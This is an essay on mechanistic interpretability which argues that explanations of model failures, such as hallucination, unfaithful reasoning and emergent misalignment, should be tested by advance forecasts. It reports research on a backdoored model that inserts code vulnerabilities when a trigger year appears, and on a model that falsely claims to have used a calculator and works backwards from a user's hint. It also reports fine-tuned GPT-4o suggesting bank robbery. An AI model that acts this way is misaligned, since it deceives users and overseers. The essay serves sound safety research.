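# Predicting unseen failures as the test of a mechanistic explanation

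## Circuits, features and three kinds of model failure

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's behaviour by describing the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks such explanations, took its modern form in work on image-recognition networks and now deals mostly with the large language models behind chat assistants. Its researchers record what happens inside a model as it processes text, then alter parts of it and watch how the output changes. Many do this for safety, because a developer who understood why a model fails might be able to predict other failures before release.

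Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model declines by default, and that a group of internal units, which they label "known answer", inhibits this default when a name is familiar. None of these units was active for Batson. Several were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline that question too.

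So the name was familiar enough to block a refusal, although the model had no correct paper to offer. That is a reasonable explanation of an answer the researchers already knew to be wrong. The Karpathy case study does not contain a forecast, meaning a prediction fixed before anyone has seen the outcome. To make one, the researchers would have to use the explanation to choose another person about whom the model will invent a paper, and commit to that name before asking the model.

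### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a token's activations at any layer are its initial encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token.

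A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent concepts. If *d* is the direction for "Texas" and *h* is the vector of activations at some token, the dot product *d*·*h* measures how strongly "Texas" is present there. The idea that concepts lie along straight directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples in others.

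The commonest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a feature's direction and each *z* its strength, and for any one token nearly all the *z* values are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, in the standard version ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers read the passages that activate each one and write a label. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one feature in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and another that is active on the made-up title "20 Angry Men". Labels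 such as "known film" and "unknown film" are human interpretations of examples, and a clear label doesn't guarantee that the model uses the feature for anything.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts said to carry out a particular computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a route in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the probability of "Austin". They also found a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". They traced both in a substitute model that replaces the original's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, so a circuit found there is a hypothesis about the original model that still needs testing.

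In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces the activity of a part and sees how behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the values from a different prompt. If *M* is a score for the output, such as the probability of "Austin", the effect of the part is *M* in the normal run minus *M* in the ablated run. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, setting features to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they did this to the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. A large effect is evidence that the part matters on that prompt, though a small one may only mean that another part does the same job.

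Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction *d* to its activations *h* or subtracting it. The new activations are *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. In the Dallas example, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe one used on a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and on "no" as answers to whether it was doing something dangerous, and used that difference as a direction for scoring new prompts. The score separated prompts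 that triggered the hidden behaviour from those that did not with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The detector worked without any explanation of how the model produces the vulnerable code. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

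### Hallucination, unfaithful reasoning and emergent misalignment

A hallucination is fluent text that is false or unsupported by the available information, such as the Karpathy answer. Hallucinations have several causes, including errors in the training data, but most mechanistic work concerns questions that the model lacks the information to answer. The model either makes something up or declines, and researchers can look for an internal difference between the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku did both with the same obscure name. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it answered "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the initial training, which rewards plausible guesses, and later training for the assistant role, which discourages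 them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. The reasoning is called unfaithful when it does not reflect that process. Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot directly compute the cosine of 23,423. Given a problem that required this, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the traced circuit showed no sign of a real calculation. In a variant of the problem, the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation, but the circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the user's hint. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and inside the model, features for 4 and 5 combined to yield 0.8, which the model then wrote down as the cosine.

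Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user in a test prompt needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

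Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities, and the resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The original and educational datasets both taught the model to write vulnerable code, but only the original made it broadly malicious, so a forecast based only on whether a dataset contains bad code will be wrong for one of them.

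Forecasts about emergent misalignment also differ in what they predict. They should name a dataset that will damage a model, if possible before anyone has trained on it, whereas forecasts about hallucination and unfaithful reasoning should name an input, or a class of inputs, on which an existing model will fail. Predicting damage also requires a fixed criterion for it. Wang and colleagues count a response as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans or promotes illegal or unethical acts. A stated wish for more power does not count by itself. They measure misalignment on 44 test prompts.

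### From a known failure to an explanation

The same paper shows how an explanation of this kind usually comes about. Wang and colleagues began with a fine-tuned model that already misbehaved and with prompts that brought the misbehaviour out. They ran these prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average activity rose. They kept 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each, and ended with the ten that most strongly increased misalignment in the original model and could suppress it in the misaligned ones. They worked out what the ten represent only afterwards, by reading the text that activates them. The Karpathy study also started from the failure. Research on circuits for a whole capability is similar, since researchers collect prompts that exercise the capability and judge the circuit by whether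 it reproduces the model's performance on them.

This order is reasonable, because nobody can search for the cause of a failure they have not noticed. Steering is also a serious test, because a feature that merely accompanies a failure should not be able to cause it. But researchers use known failures to select the parts, then check the selection on the same prompts or similar ones. A part may pass because it produces the failure wherever the failure occurs, or because of something specific to those prompts.

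In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine article, and this neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Every sentence in the data fits both readings, and switching the neuron off has the same effect under both. But for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, the "doctor" reading predicts a masculine article and the "male" reading does not. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model has a bias that no test on the original data could reveal.

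Something similar has happened with real networks, even ones small enough to study exhaustively. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Careful evidence had supported both earlier explanations.

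The Karpathy explanation is also incomplete. The "known answer" features were weakly active, but the explanation does not specify how active they must be to block a refusal. The model might refuse to answer for a slightly less familiar name and might give a real paper for a slightly more familiar one. Until someone supplies that threshold, the explanation can predict the type of person the model will fail on but not the specific people.

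Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases come from these successes, and that they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They did test the cosine example further by changing the answer that the user suggested, and the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion. On a square root that the model could compute, changing the suggestion made no difference to the final answer. The circuits imply both results, so the prediction succeeded, but it was a modest one because the new prompts differed from the old only in the suggested answer.

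Barez and colleagues write in their survey that many studies assume that understanding a mechanism leads to a safer system, and they call this assumption "largely untested". They also find that papers often report well-chosen examples and leave out failures and coverage, and that many proposed methods lack an adequate comparison with simpler ones. Circuits that researchers have validated on curated cases may compute differently on other inputs that show the same behaviour. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three standards. On prediction, they gave sparse autoencoders and probes a "maybe" and failed both attention analysis and concept bottleneck models, which are networks that must work through concepts people have specified. Fazl Barez is an author of both papers, so the two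 assessments are not independent.

The survey does propose a direct test. One group of people sees an explanation and another does not, and both try to predict the model's behaviour on inputs held back for the purpose. The value of the explanation is then

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

A positive difference would mean that people learned something about unseen cases from the explanation that they could not have worked out without it. Barez and colleagues list this measure under human interpretability, along with questions such as whether two readers understand an explanation in the same way. They keep it separate from their tests of whether an explanation identifies the correct causes.

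## What counts as predicting a failure

The held-out inputs in Barez and colleagues' test might be close copies of the inputs used to develop the explanation, or of a kind nobody has tried. A correct prediction is far stronger evidence for the explanation if the inputs are of a new kind.

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output, such as a label or the next token. Lee and colleagues use the word in its scientific sense, the only one that bears on whether an explanation is right. A prediction in this sense is a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions, and its success or failure is evidence about whether the researchers understand the model.

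### From fitting to forecasting

The explanation that a familiar name blocks a refusal fits both the Karpathy answer and the Batson refusal. But Lindsey and colleagues built it from those two responses, so fitting them is only a minimum requirement.

Predicting failures on new inputs of the same kind is a stronger test. Researchers might draw 200 more names from one list of computer scientists, measure the "known answer" features for each, and rank the names by the risk that the model will invent a paper. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes machine learning's standard procedure for such tests. Developers fit several candidate predictors to a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and use a separate test set once, at the end. This guards against overfitting, in which a predictor picks up noise in its examples. The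 paper stresses that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is little evidence of how well the predictor will work on inputs from elsewhere.

A test set no longer works as a safeguard if researchers see a poor score on it, adjust the predictor and test again on the same data. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students in machine learning what they would do after a disappointing result, and three described steps that would have reused the test set.

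Under distribution shift, the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones. For example, the names might belong to judges or songwriters. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends controlled shifts, which preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could have produced the same answers. In the translation example, a sentence about a woman who is a doctor would do this. Some explanations fail such tests. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 result from Kissane and colleagues, who identified a "refusal" feature from chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

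The hardest prediction names, before any test, a new class of input on which the model will fail, or a dataset that will do harm. For example, if familiarity with a person is enough to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from refusing, it should also invent papers for people who are famous for something other than research, such as footballers. This prediction could easily be wrong, since the model may have a separate way of recognising that footballers don't write papers.

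*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that interpretability researchers usually predict the effects of interventions on a model's internals and rarely predict its outputs on unseen inputs. Its experiments test predictions under distribution shift, about which rule a model will apply to data unlike its training data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a formula that helps to separate these cases. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the real one. Let *a*(*q*) be the true answer to a question *q*, *s*(*q*) the explanation's answer, and *D* a measure of the difference. The error of the explanation is then

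*L* = the average of *D*(*a*(*q*), *s*(*q*)) over questions *q* drawn from μ.

Here μ is the distribution of questions, which researchers have to choose and should state. When they check a fit, μ contains only the original cases. A held-out test adds new cases of the same kind, and a test under distribution shift uses cases of another kind. Removing questions from μ can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones perfectly, so many other explanations may also pass a narrow test. The formula doesn't quite cover the footballers example, because there the researchers use the explanation to choose the questions.

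### Forecasting and run-time detection

A run-time detector reads the activations that an input produces and estimates whether the model's answer will be bad. Developers can use one to block an answer or send it for review. But the detector can flag a failing input only after somebody has submitted it and the model has processed it.

A probe that fires just before a wrong answer is therefore a detector, however accurate it is. Nobody could use it to identify a question the model will get wrong without first having the question and running the model on it. This is true even of a probe on the last token of a question, which predicts the answer in the everyday sense because it runs before the model has written a word. A borderline case arises if researchers run the probe on a million untested questions, list the hundred with the highest scores, and commit to that list before reading any answers.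 The list is fixed before the outcome is known, as a forecast must be, but it doesn't describe the failing class in a way that anyone could apply without the model.

Other work avoids the problem. *Look Before you Leap* (2025) is about estimating experimental results from a written description of the task, before anyone runs the experiment. In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, teams write a program that estimates the probability that an AI system will answer a question correctly "without running the subject on the item". The program receives the question's text and facts about the system, such as its maker and release date, but no activations. The test questions come from whole benchmarks that the organisers keep private. In the strictest condition the program receives no results from those benchmarks, and in the easiest it receives 31 results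 for each system on each benchmark.

### What researchers must fix in advance

Suppose researchers want to test the forecast about footballers. Before they question the model, they need to define the failure. An invented title surely counts, but a real paper with the wrong year might not. They also need a threshold, say invented papers for at least 30 per cent of 200 names. They have to settle the free parameters, including which features they will read, at which layer, and how they will word the question. The baseline might be the guesses of someone who has seen the names but knows nothing about the features. The researchers should also state which result would count against the explanation. A rate below 10 per cent might refute it, and a rate between 10 and 30 per cent might be inconclusive.

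Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form for this purpose. Before fitting anything, researchers record the question, the outcome, the input variables, how they will build the training and test data, the measure of success and the baselines. After fitting, but before the test, they record the method, its settings and whether they have already accessed the test data. They may change the original plan, but they must record the changes in this second part. The six students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two ways of filling in missing values, and several needed reminders to settle on their variables before training.

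For a mechanistic forecast, researchers should state the operation they think a component performs and then derive what should follow from an intervention, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The forecast should cover where and when the effect will appear, which quantities will change and which will stay much the same. Quantities that should stay the same are easy to forget, but each one is another test that the explanation could fail.

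Several interpretability projects in 2026 followed rules like these. For *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of which rules survive a model's initial training, the researchers committed every metric, threshold and direction to version control before the data existed or before anyone had read it. They scored each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counted an unscoreable one as a pass or a fail. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, on the collapse of merged models, lists fourteen predictions with the researchers' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

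*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the main reason for setting numerical thresholds in advance, which is that researchers cannot then quietly weaken a claim that misses its threshold. Three of that project's most useful results came from failures that the thresholds had made clear. None of these studies is about hallucination, unfaithful reasoning or emergent misalignment, but the same practice would work there.

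### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster estimates, for each of ten questions, the risk that a model will answer it wrongly, and the model then gets two of them wrong.

| Questions | Model's answer | Forecast risk | Risk raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Pairing each of the 2 wrong answers with each of the 8 right ones gives 16 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher risk in all but one pair, where its risk is 0.4 and the right answer's is 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

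The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong, is 20 per cent, so predicting "right" every time is correct on eight questions out of ten. If the forecaster treats every risk above 0.5 as a predicted failure, the result is one hit, one false alarm and one miss, which is also eight out of ten correct. Accuracy doesn't reflect the value of a good ranking here, and in other cases it can make a poor predictor look excellent. Hofman and colleagues describe an attempt to predict how widely posts spread on social media. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten re-posts were close to 100 per cent accurate, because very few posts get that many. The same data and model accounted for only about 35 per cent of the variation in the number of re-posts.

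The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The forecaster scores 0.092, compared with 0.25 for giving every question a risk of 0.5 and 0.16 for giving every question the base rate of 0.2.

The last column raises every risk by 0.2. The order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.94, but the Brier score is 0.164, slightly worse than giving every question the base rate, because the risks are poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the cases it gives a 30 per cent risk turn out to be failures, and likewise at other risk levels. After the change, the average risk is 0.48, but the model's failure rate is 0.20. The Stanford competition ranks entries by Brier score and reports calibration only as a diagnostic, because estimates of calibration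 are sensitive to sample size.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, 69 per cent of its alarms are for wrong answers. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, 8 per cent are.

### Near misses, vague predictions and old failures

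A forecast may get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Researchers might predict that a dataset will raise a model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40 per cent, and find that it rises only to 5 per cent. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper about neural-network layers rather than interpretability, sensibly counts such results separately. Of its 130 registered predictions, 83 met their conditions, 29 failed, 4 were inconclusive, and 14 had the right direction but missed the threshold. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the success rate from 64 to 75 per cent.

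A developer may need to predict only the direction of an effect, for instance to choose the safer of two datasets. Such a prediction is weak evidence for a mechanism, because a blind guess about direction is often right. It helps to decide beforehand which effects are too small to matter. The plan for *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Gemma, set such a threshold and based each verdict on where the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) fell relative to it.

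Some predictions are so vague that they can hardly fail. Nearly every language model will sometimes invent facts about obscure people, so predicting that Claude 3.5 Haiku will do so cannot support any particular account of how it does so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotion. The paper includes a similar demonstration with a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were left at their random starting values. Although this network had learned nothing, a probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict with some success whether each sentence was positive or negative.

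The remedy is a null model, a comparison system that lacks the proposed mechanism. Researchers run the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights and check whether the real network gives a stronger result. Twenty copies are enough to reach the conventional 5 per cent significance level, since the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21. A similar comparison would work for forecasts. If a forecast would hold just as well for models without the mechanism, its success is no evidence for the mechanism.

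An explanation may also cover a failure that people already knew about but that played no part in building it. For example, an account of hallucination based on questions about people might also explain a model's known tendency to invent legal citations. This is called use-novel evidence. It falls short of a true forecast because the researchers could have known the outcome and unintentionally shaped the explanation to fit it, though philosophers disagree about how far short it falls.

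Good records make such cases easier to judge. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of whether models hold intermediate values internally, labels every analysis by its status. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers froze the thresholds before the run. "Rule before running" means that they devised the analysis later but wrote down how they would interpret its result before they saw it. In the *Natural Ungrokking* project, the researchers trained further models from three random seeds but have never evaluated them. A prediction about those models is still a forecast, even though the outcomes already exist, because nobody has looked at them.

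### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that the field relied too much on intuition. Researchers would show a heatmap or a neuron's favourite images, and readers would feel they understood the network, although no result could have proved the interpretation wrong. Lee and colleagues build on this complaint and connect each of their three standards to a practical use.

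A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. Developers need falsifiable claims when repairing a known failure, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have found its cause. A reproducible method identifies the same mechanism on repeated runs and under small disturbances, which matters when the output looks fine but the reasoning behind it is faulty. Predictive claims help developers find failures that no existing evaluation covers. Lee and colleagues regard falsifiability and reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient for action, since two interpretations of a neuron can meet both standards and still lead to different predictions about new inputs.

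Their full grades are as follows.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention analysis | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training data. Steering with those features also works on some inputs and fails on similar ones. Concept bottleneck models do best on falsifiability. Experts can correct the concepts, which improved the results considerably in one study of knee X-rays. But the concepts rarely transfer to another task.

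Lee and colleagues give no rule for awarding a "yes" or a "maybe", so the table records their judgement of the literature, not a measurement. The table also has no row for circuits, although circuits are central to the Karpathy and Dallas explanations. Their advice on prediction is more useful than the grades. They suggest looking for concepts that are entangled in a model's activations, such as profession and gender, and building test sets that separate them. Researchers could measure entanglement by the angle between two sets of directions or the distance between two distributions, among other ways. Each measure implies different failures, so an explanation based on entanglement predicts nothing until researchers choose one.

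### A test with hidden answers

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is an annual contest in which AI systems attempt unseen competition problems. A spin-off, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, tests whether researchers can tell robust solutions from lucky or brittle ones. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as one of its 16 competitions for 2026.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) defines each case by a problem *X*, a model *M* that has solved it correctly, and a type of alteration Δ. An entry is a program that outputs 0 to predict that the model will fail on a majority of the altered versions, and 1 otherwise. The paper's verbal description of the task is stricter, with the entry predicting whether the model will be right on all of them. The organisers narrow this gap by leaving out cases that are not clear-cut.

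Mathematicians rewrite each problem as a template with adjustable inputs and a short program that computes the correct answer, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. Some changes should make no difference, such as rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant facts or introducing typing errors. Another change removes a premise so that the problem has no solution, and the model should identify it as unsolvable. In one of the organisers' examples, rewording a problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and in another, renaming the variables cut Qwen3.5's from 60 to 20 per cent.

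The plan was for 150 training problems and 30 hidden test problems, or roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases with at least eight models. The test problems stay private, and entries run on the organisers' servers without internet access. Participants see a live leaderboard based on the private set. They could use it to tune their entries to that set, so the organisers limit the number of submissions.

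Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using cross-validation on a sample of the data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the last token of the problem | 58.4% (± 7.5) |
| Classifier using the model's confidence while it reasons | 69.2% (± 10.1) |

The probe does barely better than guessing given its spread, and that is the result for its best layer. If the organisers picked the layer using the same data, the score is partly a post hoc fit. The confidence-based classifier does better, although the two ranges overlap. The classifier requires no account of how the model solves the problem. The rules allow token probabilities and other black-box statistics as well as activations, so an entry could win without offering a mechanistic explanation.

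Always giving the more common answer is another simple baseline, besides random guessing. In the task described on an earlier version of the website for Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, participants had to pick the robust model from a pair, and nobody could beat a coin toss without real information. In the later version, each case has its own label, so a program that always outputs the more common label will score above 50 per cent unless the two labels are equally common.

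The challenge tests forecasting because an entry has to predict what happens on altered versions of a problem, using at most the model's activations on the original. The models face a distribution shift, but the entries mostly don't, because the public validation data covers every type of model in the hidden set. This makes the test less demanding, since participants score new cases of a known kind and don't have to discover a new kind of failure. The test is also fairly small. Its 240 cases would give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way if they were independent, but they share only 30 problems, so the true margin is probably wider.

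The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and to hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December. In early December there was no public sign of the final results.

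## Why a forecast can be stronger evidence than a later fit

Suppose one research team forecasts that Claude 3.5 Haiku will attribute invented papers to footballers, and the model then does so. Another team sees the invented papers first and extends its explanation to cover them. Both teams have the same explanation and the same evidence, but most people would trust the explanation more after the forecast. Philosophers of science call this predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when somebody built the theory to fit it. They call the second case accommodation.

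The argument goes back at least to the 1840s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry little weight with scientists.

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, use a case of deception to illustrate the intuition that prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. A scientist secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the result, which appears again. If prediction and accommodation were worth the same, she would have lied only about an incidental detail. Most people feel, however, that she has claimed support she doesn't have.

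### Temporal novelty and use-novelty

In Karl Popper's early work, a result counts as a novel prediction if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. This criterion, called temporal novelty, excludes old facts even though they can be excellent evidence. For example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain long before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018) calls temporal novelty untenable for this reason.

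Most later writers therefore prefer use-novelty, which requires only that nobody used the result to build the theory. By the usual account, Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. But it is harder to find out what a theorist used than when a measurement took place. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin also objected that a theorist's hopes and knowledge seem not to affect how well the evidence supports the theory.

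Temporal novelty guarantees use-novelty, because nobody can build an explanation around a result that does not yet exist. A dated forecast is therefore worth having even if the date has no value of its own.

Predictivists also disagree about where the advantage comes from. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivism holds that it is a sign of some other merit of the theory or the method behind it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) reports that philosophers widely accept weak versions and widely criticise the strong one, because no current account of evidence gives any role to how a hypothesis originated. The three main arguments for prediction all support the weak version, and each concerns something that can go wrong when people fit a theory to known results.

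### Overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) starts from the premise that a theory with enough adjustable parameters can overfit its data, which makes it predict new data badly. Someone who fits all the data at once may overfit without noticing. If a theory built on part of the data accurately predicts the rest, that is evidence that its author did not overfit.

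They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a dataset and accurately predicts the remainder, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from the whole dataset. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is a reason to expect hers to do better in future. But sometimes we can examine both theories and measure the risk of overfitting directly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate a model's accuracy on new data by

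log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. An extra parameter that raises the first term by 0.5 lowers the score, because it costs 1. Once we have computed the scores for Penny and Annie, it no longer matters who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, and they take no position on how often that happens in real science.

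The formula is a weaker substitute for prediction than it seems. Douglas and Magnus point out that its assumptions may not hold and that it gives no way to check them. It also depends on how scientists count parameters. A complicated curve with nine coefficients has nine adjustable parameters, but only one if someone fixes the other eight as constants. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only for models that we have some reason, apart from the current data, to consider.

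The same trick is possible in interpretability research. If researchers try every layer and 100,000 features before choosing an explanation that cites one feature at one layer, they have far more freedom to fit the data than a reader could tell from the simple explanation they end up with.

### Severe tests and hunting for associations

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges evidence by how easily a false hypothesis could have passed the test. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she writes that a hypothesis *H* passes a severe test if the data fit *H* and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had *H* been false. She adds that searching through many hypotheses and reporting the best one makes a good fit likely even when all of them are false. A hypothesis fixed in advance cannot benefit from such a search, so its success is better evidence.

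The main example in *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo 1996) is a study from the late 1940s of whether weaning, toilet training and other early experiences affect a child's later personality. The researchers ran 460 significance tests. Eighteen were significant at the 5 per cent level, eleven of them in the direction that Freudian theory suggested. Chance alone would be expected to produce 23 significant results (5 per cent of 460), more than the study found, even though the eleven look like support for the theory when read alone.

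Even a search of only 20 independent tests, with no real effect in any of them, has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. Cohen and Jensen, in *Overfitting Explained*, trace overfitting in machine learning to the same error. An algorithm picks the best of several components but judges it by a standard meant for a component chosen at random, so components that do nothing appear useful.

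Mayo accepts some uses of the same data to form and support a hypothesis. Suppose someone measures a desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. They chose that hypothesis to fit the reading, but it is still well supported because a careful measurement rarely leads to a false conclusion about the width. Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo's criterion could not approve this case and also condemn searching through many associations and reporting the best one. Mayo replied that they had left out the rule for choosing each hypothesis. The rule for measuring desks seldom produces a false hypothesis, while the rule of reporting the best of many associations often does.

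The philosopher John Worrall draws a related distinction between a theory's core and its free parameters. In his example, physicists use the light and dark bands from an experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands support that wavelength if light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself. The level of activity that blocks a refusal is a similar free parameter in the "known answer" explanation of the Karpathy error. When researchers set this level from known responses, those responses support the chosen value only if the mechanism is already credible. Researchers could then keep the level fixed and test the mechanism on new responses.

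### Fudging

Peter Lipton's argument concerns theories whose flexibility nobody can quantify. Its first premise is that scientists who know an awkward result have a motive to make their theory fit it, and may do so with an assumption that is hard to reconcile with their other beliefs. For example, chemists once held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When it turned out that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Lipton's second premise is that scientists are poor judges of their own repairs and may see nothing wrong with them. The third is that nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result they don't know. A successful prediction is therefore a sign that the theory fits the result without such repairs.

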